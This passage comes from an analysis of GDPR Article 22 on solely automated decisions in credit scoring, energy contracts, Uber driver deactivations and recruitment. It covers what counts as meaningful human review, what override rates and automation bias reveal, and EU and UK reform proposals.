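However, offering review on request is not enough for a bureau without an exception, because the safeguards do not replace an exception. Such a bureau has to involve a person before the score goes out, stop producing scores that lenders treat as decisive, or find an exception that applies. The Bamberg order shows how odd the first option is in practice. The court prohibited SCHUFA from producing the claimant's scores by solely automated means and from passing on scores made that way. He also wanted SCHUFA to send lenders scores that a person had helped to produce, but the court found no rule that obliges SCHUFA to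 report a score about him at all. SCHUFA can therefore comply by reporting no score, which might not help the claimant, since his problem is that banks refuse him. The case has since gone to the higher regional court.

Routine review at the bureau would also be expensive. If staff spent one minute on each of SCHUFA's 320,000 daily inquiries, it would take about 5,300 hours a day, the full-time work of roughly 670 people, and a minute is too short to examine anything properly.

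A bureau employee can help in individual cases where the underlying data are wrong, for example by noticing that the file mixes up two people with the same name or lists a paid debt as still open. She can do less when the data are right. The score reflects how often people with similar records failed to pay, and changing it because the applicant sounds reliable would replace a tested estimate with a guess. She also doesn't know the applicant's salary or savings.

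The loan officer can ask for payslips and approve the loan despite the score. But she usually can't tell why the score is low, so she may be giving weight to an error that only the bureau could find. An applicant with a wrong score may therefore need two reviews, first by the bureau to correct the score and then by the lender to reconsider the loan.

### An electricity contract that lasted a minute

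An Austrian case from October 2023 shows how unclear it can be who is responsible for an automated rejection. A man used an agent to apply online for electricity and gas from the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. He received an email welcoming him as a customer and, within a minute, another rejecting him because of poor creditworthiness. The supplier's software had obtained a risk score of 403 from the credit bureau KSV1870, on a scale where higher is worse, and it apparently rejected every applicant with a score of 400 or more. The supplier told him to address any questions to KSV1870, which maintained that only the supplier had decided. *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870*, published by the privacy organisation noyb when it filed a complaint for him in August 2024, describes the bureau and its customers as each passing responsibility for an individual review to the other.

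The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), decided the complaint on 25 September 2025. It applied the SCHUFA judgment to both firms and found that each had made a solely automated decision. KSV1870 had no contract with the man, no consent from him and no law to rely on, so its scoring was unlawful. The authority prohibited it from calculating such scores about him for automated decisions unless he agrees. The authority accepted Unsere Wasserkraft's automated decision as necessary for entering into a contract. Both firms had given him too little information and had to give him an explanation.

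He did get human attention from both. On 10 January 2024, twelve weeks after the rejection, the supplier offered him a contract on less favourable terms, but he had already signed with a competitor at a worse price than the one he had first applied for. When he later threatened in a letter to sue over wrong data, KSV1870 treated the letter as a request for correction and had his score checked manually. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that on 20 March 2024 his score improved from 403 to 337 and his estimated risk of default fell from 3.53% to 1.98%.

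With a score of 337, he would have been well under the supplier's cut-off. But the supplier had reconsidered his application ten weeks before the bureau corrected the score, so it based its offer on the old one. It is unclear what the bureau's employee found. heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent* describes the first score as incorrect, while PPC Land reported no obvious change in the underlying data. One case can't show how often such checks help, but here a manual check at the bureau would have reversed the outcome if it had come before the supplier's review.

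noyb had argued that the man should have been able to use his rights before the supplier rejected him. The authority disagreed. It held that people can invoke the safeguards in Article 22(3) only after an unfavourable decision, since hardly anyone would want a favourable one reviewed. That does not explain why a supplier could not hear an applicant before it turns him down.

The authority accepted automation at the supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, because it considered the staff needed for manual review economically unreasonable. The company received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. At 30 minutes each, even 6,000 would take 3,000 hours, or about 18 full-time employees. This reason matters most for setting a minimum level of human involvement, because it makes full automation easier to justify the more people a firm decides about.

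The calculation is also based on staff checking every application. The supplier could instead have accepted applicants with good scores automatically and had a person check only those its software was about to reject. If those were one in ten applicants, a figure chosen only for illustration, the checks would take 300 hours a month, which is less than the work of two full-time employees. The authority did not consider this option. Its decision was not final when noyb (2025) reported it, and noyb expected both companies to appeal.

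## When a reviewer counts as deciding, and how often reviewers change the outcome

A firm with no exception to rely on can still use software for significant decisions if a person has a real part in each one, because the decision is then not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. The cheapest way to involve people would be to hire a few to click "confirm". How much human work the prohibition creates therefore depends on what courts and regulators accept as a real part, and on what reviewers do in that role.

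### The test for meaningful involvement

The GDPR does not define meaningful human involvement, so lawyers start from the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the working party, endorsed the guidelines on 25 May 2018. Under them, a reviewer whose involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 needs authority, competence and all the relevant data, much as one who reviews decisions on request does. A firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, so the review must also be more than a token gesture.

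The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has worked out in most detail when a reviewer counts as deciding. Its *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is a consultation draft from March, written for the people who design human review and those who carry it out. The final version followed in July. In the accompanying press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority repeats that the intervention must not be merely symbolic.

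Formal permission to disagree does not by itself give a reviewer authority. In one of the draft's examples, monitoring software alerts a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to change an entry in the system. Reviewers may also avoid overruling the software because they expect punishment if they turn out to be wrong.

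To be competent, a reviewer needs to understand roughly how the software produces its results and how often they are wrong. Another question in the draft is whether she could make the decision without the software. A loan officer who has only ever worked from scores might be unable to do so, even if she knows the scoring model well.

The reviewer also needs access to the facts, including those the software doesn't have. Software may flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late when he was at the dentist, or treat an insurance claim as fraud because of a misplaced comma. A reviewer can spot these mistakes only if she can see the worker's diary or the original claim form. The Dutch authority says a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge which information matters. In the car-loan example, an officer who sees only a name, a score and a red warning light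 has very little to review.

The remaining requirement, that review be more than routine approval, depends largely on time. The Dutch authority sets no minimum because a suitable time depends on the decision, but employers can still calculate how long a reviewer has for each case. An officer who must review 200 refusals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which is enough to notice an empty field but not to call an applicant about two missed payments.

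British law states the test in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this definition must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers may also specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that certain arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement, so a government could change how many reviewers firms need without amending the definition.

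*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has criteria much like the Dutch ones but is more explicit about how many cases a person has to review. The reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision about a person, and must do so before the firm puts the decision into effect. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases have had no human involvement. If a lender checks a 5% sample of its refusals, the other 95% still count as decisions made by software alone.

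This guidance does not bind anyone in the EU, but the same conclusion follows from the wording of Article 22, which concerns a decision about a person, not a firm's process as a whole. The ICO also treats a decision as lacking meaningful human involvement if a person reviews it only on request. In one of its examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result.

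Regulators are less clear about whether a person counts as deciding when they check a finished recommendation just before it takes effect, as many lenders would have them do. The Dutch authority considers this check less meaningful because the software has in effect already decided, but accepts that a thorough analysis at this stage can be enough. It prefers that the software supply part of the information and a person draw the conclusion.

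The organisation must be able to prove all this. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) advised the Dutch government that software may select tax returns and benefit applications for closer inspection if meaningful human review follows. The tax administration, the Belastingdienst, listed among the authority's concerns in its published response that this review did not always take place, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate it. For a regulator, a review that cannot be demonstrated is much the same as one that did not happen, so the ICO tells organisations to keep a record of how a person was involved in each decision.

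### Uber's risk team in Kraków

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted information about the software used to manage them. The GDPR gives people a right to learn the logic behind a solely automated decision, so in the case about blocked accounts the judges had to examine what Uber's reviewers did.

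Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said that software flagged possible fraud and that employees of a risk team in Kraków then investigated every case by hand. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's note on the case, describes two employees who followed set protocols. A lower court had accepted in 2021 that this was enough human involvement.

The appeal judges disagreed. They concluded that Uber had not shown the investigations to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to *April 2023*, a case summary by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects labour-market information. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after the first warning and temporary block, and decided on permanent deactivation only after talking to them.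 Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, describes the outcome as a rejection of Uber's "human in the loop" argument. Three of the four drivers won their claims.

The drivers did not have to prove that Uber's reviewers in Kraków were inattentive, which would have been very hard from outside the company. Uber lost because it couldn't show that the reviewers were attentive. Records of reviewers clearing drivers might have changed the result, so firms have a practical reason to record how often their reviewers override the system.

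It is less clear whether reviewers must always talk to the person concerned. The working party's guidelines do not require a conversation before the decision, but the lack of one counted against Uber. An accusation of fraud depends on what someone did and why, and the accused person often knows things that are not in the file. For a refusal based on low income, a court might well accept a careful reading of payslips without a call.

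The Ola judgment concerned less visible decisions. According to WageIndicator, drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides, and part of the dispute was whether these significantly affected them. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on all three judgments, reports that the court largely granted the drivers' requests. The drivers won information, but the Uber judgment did not order the company to restore the accounts or to have someone competent reconsider them.

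### The fine on Uber in 2026

The Dutch data protection authority later examined Uber's deactivations itself and, in a decision dated 17 August 2026, fined the company €824,990,000. Four days later, Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the fine would be the second-largest so far under the GDPR. The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. It reached the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

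The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber violated the prohibition in Article 22 and told drivers too little about its automated decisions. The fine covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud. It also temporarily suspended drivers whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently blocked them if their ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

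Uber disputes the facts as well as the amount. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually short, that it never made them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also said that few drivers were affected, and that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers the software suspended temporarily. By 8 October 2026, Uber had stopped the practices and appealed, and no court had given a final ruling.

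If the fine survives, it will be strong evidence that the prohibition can force a large company to involve people in its automated decisions. The breach was deciding without a person, whether or not any driver had asked for a review. But the authority acted on a complaint from many drivers, backed by an organisation, so the case does not show that regulators look for firms without reviewers on their own initiative.

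The authority's decision also gives little guidance on how good a review has to be, because the authority found that nobody had done anything. In the 2023 judgment, the Amsterdam judges found that people had done something, but too little. That judgment is therefore more useful to a lender whose staff spend two minutes on each refusal.

A newer case against Uber would apply the test to decisions about individual rides. In a collective claim brought in 2026, the foundation WIE International alleges that Uber's software breaches Article 22 when it sets the driver's pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets the offer. If a court agreed and found no exception, Uber would have to change how pricing and allocation work, because staff could not review each ride while the customer waits.

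### Employers who believed their staff decided

Uber knew that its software was blocking people, but employers may not realise when their recruitment software is making decisions. The British regulator, the ICO, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The main finding of its report, *Recruitment rewired*, is that many employers are probably making solely automated decisions about candidates. Most of them thought their tools only supported decisions that people made, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

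Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 100 applications. Software alone has turned away the other 1,900 people, though the recruiter may well believe that she chose whom to interview. The ICO therefore wants employers that use human review to apply it consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage.

The employers volunteered to take part, and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings cannot show what share of all employers have the problem. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator are perhaps more careful than the rest, in which case the problem would be more common among employers overall. More evidence may come from the EU, where the EDPB has chosen automated recruitment for its 2027 joint enforcement action. National authorities will examine the practice in their own countries and compare results.

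### What override rates show

The override rate is the obvious number for a regulator to ask for. The Dutch authority describes checking it as a simple method and a starting point for further investigation. The ICO took a similar line in 2019. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2019) explained that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software, but only if they also cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

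The best-known example of reviewers rarely changing the outcome comes from Poland. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 questions about their situation and readiness to work. The profile determined which kinds of help a person could get. The caseworker who conducted the interview could change the profile. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported government figures showing that caseworkers changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, about one in 170.

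Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused a woman will attack her again. Officers may override its score if the evidence contradicts it. Satariano and Toll Pifarré reported in *The New York Times* in 2024 that officers accepted the score about 95% of the time.

Neither number shows whether the reviewers were any good. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overturns. The override rate *r* is then

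$$r = e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

The same *r* can come from very different values of *e* and *d*. The table has invented figures for 1,000 cases.

| System and reviewer | Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | Correct results overturned | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, alert reviewer | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0.8% | 2 |
| Poor system, passive reviewer | 160 | 8 | 0 | 0.8% | 152 |
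| Accurate system, distrustful reviewer | 10 | 8 | 99 | 10.7% | 101 |

A regulator who saw only the override rate could not tell an alert reviewer from a passive one, and might prefer a reviewer who distrusts the system to either. A legal minimum override rate would be a bad idea, because staff could meet it by overturning decisions at random.

To separate these cases, a firm can estimate *d* directly by planting errors in the reviewers' queue, which the Dutch authority calls mystery shopping. If a second reader also checks the overrides to estimate *f*, the equation gives the software's error rate:

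$$e = \frac{r-f}{d-f}$$

If a reviewer overrides 0.8% of recommendations, never wrongly, and catches 80% of planted errors, then an estimated 1% of recommendations are wrong. If she catches only 5% of planted errors, the estimate rises to 16%. This estimate is rough, since planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, but it is much more informative than the override rate alone.

For the Polish case, the Dutch authority cites research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) on how caseworkers used the program. The caseworkers' handbook stated that the system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped design it warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and said they would have to explain themselves. The authority concludes that caseworkers rarely overrode the program because they feared punishment for errors. The caseworkers' passivity is therefore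 a far better explanation for how rarely they did so than the program's accuracy, although it remains unknown how many profiles were wrong.

A recorded override rate can also miss part of what reviewers do. A caseworker who expects an unsuitable profile might phrase a question differently or enter a more helpful answer before the program calculates the profile. This changes the outcome, but the statistics show no override. Lenders face the same problem if loan officers can adjust an applicant's stated income before running the score.

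The Spanish figure is harder to interpret. *The New York Times* also reported a judicial review of 98 killings in which VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. This doesn't prove that officers should have overruled the system more often. If most women in the system have low ratings, many of the killings will fall in that group even when the ratings are fairly good. Judging the officers' decisions would require knowing what they could see in those 55 files and how many similar files ended without violence.

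### Reviewers who trust the software too much

People who work with software tend to accept its output too readily, even when it contradicts what they know or see. Researchers call this automation bias. It can occur even when reviewers often overrule the software, as a London police trial of live facial recognition shows. Cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and officers judged each match before anyone intervened. Fussey and Murray (2019), who observed the trial for the University of Essex, counted 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 of them, an override rate of 38%, and judged the other 26 credible. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, only eight of whom the software had identified correctly.

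Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in only about 20% of cases and the most experienced in about 46%. A regulator would probably have approved this arrangement, since all the radiologists had the image in front of them and the training and authority to judge it themselves.

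The Dutch authority also warns of the opposite error, algorithmic aversion, in which people underrate software that they know to be more accurate than they are. This happens particularly when the software makes decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. A bank that trains its staff to be suspicious of the software may get more overrides and worse decisions, as in the last row of the table.

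The most relevant evidence on hiring and lending comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that the researchers had programmed to be fair, and the others used a generic system whose recommendations were discriminatory.

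The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic system, which discriminated, as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent that discrimination. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, though their own prejudices still affected the results. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

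The override rate would not have revealed the problem, because reviewers overrode the system about as often whether or not it discriminated. A loan officer who sees one refused woman with a middling income cannot know that the system approves men with the same income. The pattern becomes visible only across many cases, so an analyst with the whole dataset has to compare refusals by group. An experiment cannot reproduce years of working with one system, during which staff might learn how it tends to behave. Even so, this one gives little support to the idea that having a person in each decision will protect applicants against discrimination.

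Regulators and researchers have proposed ways to make reviewers more independent. The Dutch authority suggests having them decide some cases before they see the software's result, or mixing randomly chosen cases into the queue so that they cannot assume the software flagged everyone in it for a reason. It also recommends neutral colours in place of red risk scores. Changing the colours costs almost nothing, but having staff decide first costs about as much as deciding without software, which removes most of the saving that led the firm to automate. A lender that takes the legal test seriously will therefore spend more on each review and, under the cost rule for when review pays, would voluntarily review fewer cases.

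### Green's case against human oversight rules

Results like these led the researcher Ben Green to argue that such rules may do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of software in public administration. Green argues from empirical evidence that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them, which is to judge when the software is wrong and correct it. Requiring oversight therefore creates a false sense of security, Green argues, and lets agencies justify flawed or controversial systems by pointing to the person overseeing them. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, although she neither chose the system nor had a realistic chance of catching its errors.

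Green would require an agency to justify using the software for the decision at all, and to show with evidence that the human oversight it proposes works. This justification would need democratic review and approval before the agency could use the software.

Article 22 is vulnerable to this criticism because a person's involvement takes the decision outside the prohibition, and the applicant then also loses the safeguards in Article 22(3). If the reviewer is ineffective but passes the legal test, the applicant gets no useful review and has no right to demand one under that article. She might have been better off with an openly automated decision that she could contest.

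The best reply to Green is that some reviewers do catch errors, so his empirical claim is too general. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score from software to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them which scores were faulty. This was true even when departing from the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022) later compared the workers' decisions with those the software would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated would have been 20% with the software alone, and was 9% with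 the workers deciding.

Unlike the participants in many experiments, the workers in Allegheny had listened to the call or read the report, so they knew facts that did not enter the score, and they worked with the same tool for years. In the radiology study, by contrast, the readers and the software used the same image, and the readers deferred to the software. Reviewers seem most useful when they have information of their own. Access to the facts may therefore be the most important requirement in the legal test, although firms can satisfy authority and competence far more cheaply with a job description and a training course.

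This answers only part of Green's objection. It shows that human review can work, but nobody has shown that it usually does in banks, job centres or recruitment departments. The two positions are closer in practice than they look, because Green wants an institution to prove that its reviewers are effective before relying on them, and the Amsterdam court refused to count Uber's reviewers because the company could not prove that they had done anything of substance. If other courts follow it and begin to ask for planted-error tests or records of changed outcomes, a firm could no longer use a token reviewer to get around the prohibition.

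Such a firm would have to either pay people to study the payslips and call the applicants or find an exception that lets it do without these reviewers.

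## The exceptions that allow decisions without a person, and moves to widen them

Article 22(2) of the GDPR lets software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, if EU or national law authorises it, or if that person has explicitly consented to it. When any one of these exceptions applies, Article 22 does not require a lender, for example, to have anyone look at an application before the software decides.

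| Lender's ground | Human review before the decision | Human review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No exception | A person must take a real part in every significant decision | No right to it under Article 22 |
| Contract | None | On request |
| Explicit consent | None for people who consent | On request |
| Law | Whatever that law demands | On request, plus whatever else that law demands |

An exception covers a whole type of decision, so a lender that qualifies for one can automate every decision of that type. The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data. If a decision uses information about someone's health, for example, a contract alone is not enough, and paragraph 4 requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

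### Consent, and the people who refuse it

Consent is one of the exceptions, but the GDPR requires it to be informed and freely given. If a lender asks for consent through a box on its online form and turns away everyone who leaves the box empty, applicants have no free choice. A lender that relies on consent therefore needs a second route, in which a person decides, for applicants who do not want software to decide alone.

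Unlike review under paragraph 3, this route brings in a person before the decision, and it is open to applicants whom the software would have approved. Loan officers still decide only the applications of people who decline automation, which would be 180 a month if 2% of 9,000 monthly applicants declined. The design of the form will affect that number, because few people will pick "answer in five working days" when it appears next to "answer in ten seconds", even if five days is an honest estimate of how long a loan officer needs.

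Consent is an unreliable basis for automated decisions when one side has much more power than the other. Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, people are unlikely to consent freely in such cases, especially to a public authority, and the same doubt arises with employers. People can also withdraw consent at any time, although this does not make an earlier decision unlawful. A private lender has good reason to prefer the contract exception, which does not require it to ask applicants whether they accept automation.

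### What "necessary for a contract" means

The contract exception applies if "the decision" is necessary for entering into or performing a contract. For a loan, regulators ask whether the lender needs to make the decision without a person. They use this narrower test because every loan requires a decision. If that were enough, every credit decision would qualify and the word "necessary" would exclude nothing.

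The strict answer follows from how the Court of Justice reads Article 6 of the GDPR, which allows firms to use personal data when this is necessary for a contract. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's use of personal data, the court held that such use must be objectively indispensable to the main purpose of the contract. It is not enough that the use is helpful or that the contract mentions it, and the firm must have no workable, less intrusive alternative. If "necessary" means the same in Article 22, a lender that could feasibly have people make the decisions cannot rely on the contract exception. Few ordinary loans would pass this test, because banks lent money long before they had scoring software.

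On a lenient reading, a large volume of cases can make automation necessary. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines support both this reading and a stricter one. They state that automation is not necessary if other effective and less intrusive means exist, but also that routine human involvement can be impractical because of the quantity of data. Their example is an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a position and uses software to draw up a shortlist. The Austrian data protection authority reasoned similarly when it accepted automated refusals by the electricity supplier Unsere Wasserkraft.

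A consumer loan example shows how much these answers differ. Suppose a lender receives 9,000 applications a month for loans averaging €8,000, and its software would approve 6,000 and refuse 3,000. A loan officer costs €45 an hour and needs 20 minutes for each application.

| What loan officers examine | Hours a month | Cost a month | Cost per approved loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 3,000 | €135,000 | €22.50 |
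| Only the applications that the software would refuse | 1,000 | €45,000 | €7.50 |

Under the strict reading, the option in the second row is a workable alternative that costs less than 0.1% of the average loan, so the lender may not let software alone refuse applicants. A lenient court might look only at the first row, where the lender would need about 20 full-time employees, and accept that automation is necessary.

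The argument from volume is weaker for lenders than for employers. A lender ten times as large would need ten times as many loan officers, but it would also make ten times as many loans, so the cost per loan would still be €7.50. The employer in the working party's example has one position to fill however many people apply, so each extra application adds to its costs but brings in no income. If this difference matters, the number of applications should not by itself excuse a bank from having a person decide.

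A small loan or a fast transaction is a better reason to decide without a person. If a shopper wants to pay for €200 headphones in instalments, a €7.50 review could use up much of the lender's profit, and she will not wait at an online checkout while someone reads her payslips. Some contracts require decisions faster than any person could make them, such as fraud checks on card payments. Under the strict reading, the contract exception therefore still has some use, but not much in ordinary lending.

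Lenders can also argue that using a person is not obviously less intrusive. A loan officer who reads bank statements may learn about an illness or a divorce, while a scoring model only processes the figures. This is a fair point about privacy, but if only this kind of privacy counted, software would nearly always be preferred, and the prohibition would protect almost nobody from decisions made by a machine alone. The comparison therefore has to give some weight to the human judgement that the prohibition is meant to secure.

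The wording best fits a middle position, in which automation is necessary if that kind of contract would be unworkable at its usual price and speed when people had to examine the likely refusals. On this test, a lender could use software alone to decide on credit for small purchases at a checkout, but probably not to refuse the car loan. The Court of Justice did not have to decide how strict the test is in the SCHUFA case, because it was examining the bureau's score, not the bank's refusal.

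Even a lenient test gives credit bureaus little help. The exception refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller". A bureau has some room to argue from the indefinite article that the person's contract with the lender is enough, but the regional court in Bamberg rejected SCHUFA's broad reading.

### Germany's attempt to authorise scoring by law

Under the legal exception, a legislature can authorise automated decisions for a whole industry, even if automation is not necessary, provided that the law contains suitable safeguards. These must include review on request, and the legislature can add more.

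Germany has done so in other fields. Its tax code allows tax offices to issue fully automated assessments, but requires their risk-management systems to select enough cases at random for officials to examine thoroughly. The code does not specify how many. Under section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act, an insurer may decide a claim automatically if it grants what the customer asked for. If it does not, the section allows automation only when the insurer applies binding fee rules for medical treatment, and the customer can then ask for a person to intervene. For any other refusal, the insurer must rely on a different exception or involve a person.

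The German rule on credit scoring, section 31 of the same act, gives applicants no comparable right to a human reviewer, to a hearing or to contest the result. The section, which SCHUFA hoped would cover its scoring, sets conditions on the quality of the calculation. Firms may use a score in decisions about contracts only if a recognised statistical method produced it from demonstrably relevant data. The score may not rest on address data alone, and the section restricts which unpaid debts may count.

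The section also contains no rule on calculating scores, which is why the Wiesbaden judges doubted that it was an exception. The Court of Justice said that if section 31 is incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA has no legal basis and breaches the prohibition. It also said that a national law, including any replacement for section 31, cannot fix in advance that a bureau's interest in scoring always outweighs the interests of the person it scores, because individual circumstances may lead to the opposite result.

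In February 2024 the German government proposed replacing section 31 with a new section 37a. The bill would have authorised firms both to calculate and to use scores for decisions about contracts, closing the gap that troubled the Wiesbaden judges. But it would also have banned the scoring of minors and any scores based on people's names, home addresses, social media data or payments into and out of their bank accounts. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early in 2025.

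A law on this model would make scores fairer in some respects without requiring anyone to review them. It would also apply to lenders as well as credit bureaus, because the 2024 bill covered both calculating scores and using them. A lender could have relied on the bill for its own automated refusals and avoided the argument about whether they were necessary for a contract.

### The Digital Omnibus

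In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws, including the GDPR. A separate part on AI would postpone duties under the AI Act. The Commission said it wanted to simplify the rules without weakening protection. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree before the GDPR changes become law.

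The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft of 20 February, contains the Commission's version of Article 22 and the governments' first changes to it. The Commission's version replaced the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a rule that a decision may be solely automated "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. This would have confirmed the Court of Justice's holding that the article is a prohibition, but it removed the language of an individual right.

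The larger change was a clause under which the contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". This would end the strict reading, under which a lender loses the exception if its loan officers could have handled the refusals. The proposal's recital 38 added that if several equally effective automated solutions exist, the firm should use the less intrusive one. The necessity test would therefore still require a comparison with alternatives, but only with automated ones.

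In the invented example, the strict reading would require the lender to have a person examine all 3,000 refusals. With the clause, a person would have to examine only those whose applicants asked, which would be 90 if 3% did. The Commission left the safeguards in paragraph 3 in place. It also proposed to relax, in some simple relationships, the duty to tell people how their data is used, but not when a firm makes automated decisions under Article 22.

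The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. By then, the governments had begun to move away from the Commission's text. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first Council draft appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure. EDRi welcomed this, and in *The Digital Omnibus* it called the article one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

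The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April, explains that the second draft took further account of the joint opinion and kept the prohibition, its limited exceptions and its form as a right. But recital 38 would bring back part of the Commission's idea by stating that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to make the decision. The presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's meetings, described this as a clarification to make the provision easier to apply to contracts.

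The next draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, restored the words "right not to be subject" in the article. Its recital 38 went further than the April summary by stating explicitly that the fact that a person could make a decision does not prevent a firm from automating it. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the negotiating mandate that the presidency put to the member states' ambassadors in June, appears to keep that sentence.

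It is less certain whether the clause also survived in the article, but the presidency had probably confined the idea to the recital. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note of 11 June, lists the ways the draft simplifies the GDPR and does not mention Article 22. That would be a strange omission if the article still contained a clause that firms had reason to welcome.

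Recitals do not bind courts in the way that articles do, so the clause's location matters. If it is in Article 22, the strict reading of "necessary" no longer holds. If it is only in a recital, a lender can cite it as evidence of what the legislators meant, and many courts would probably follow it. An applicant could reply that the word "necessary" is still in the article, that the Court of Justice has interpreted that word strictly elsewhere in the GDPR, and that legislators who wanted a different meaning could have changed the article.

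The governments did not agree on a common position until 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that Parliament was expected to settle its own position in February 2027. It is unclear whether the October position keeps the clause, and if so, whether it does so in the article or only in the recital. The current Article 22 continues to apply until the governments and Parliament agree on a final text.

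The same drafts would also affect requests for human review. The GDPR already allows a firm to refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The May draft's recital 35 would treat a request as excessive if the firm can show an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim damages. This should not affect a car buyer who wants her loan reconsidered. But if contracts excuse lenders from routine human review, a request becomes her only way to get a person involved, and any new ground for refusing it matters more.

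### The British reform

The United Kingdom has gone further than the Omnibus would. It kept the GDPR as national law after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. In most cases, a firm no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision. It must have a lawful ground for using the data, as for any other use, and provide safeguards, which include telling people about the decision, letting them comment on it and contest it, and giving them a human reviewer on request.

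The old approach still applies to decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data, such as health records. Software may make these decisions alone only under narrow conditions. Ministers can add to the safeguards by regulation. A future government might use this power to make lenders check a sample of their refusals, but the Act itself does not require this.

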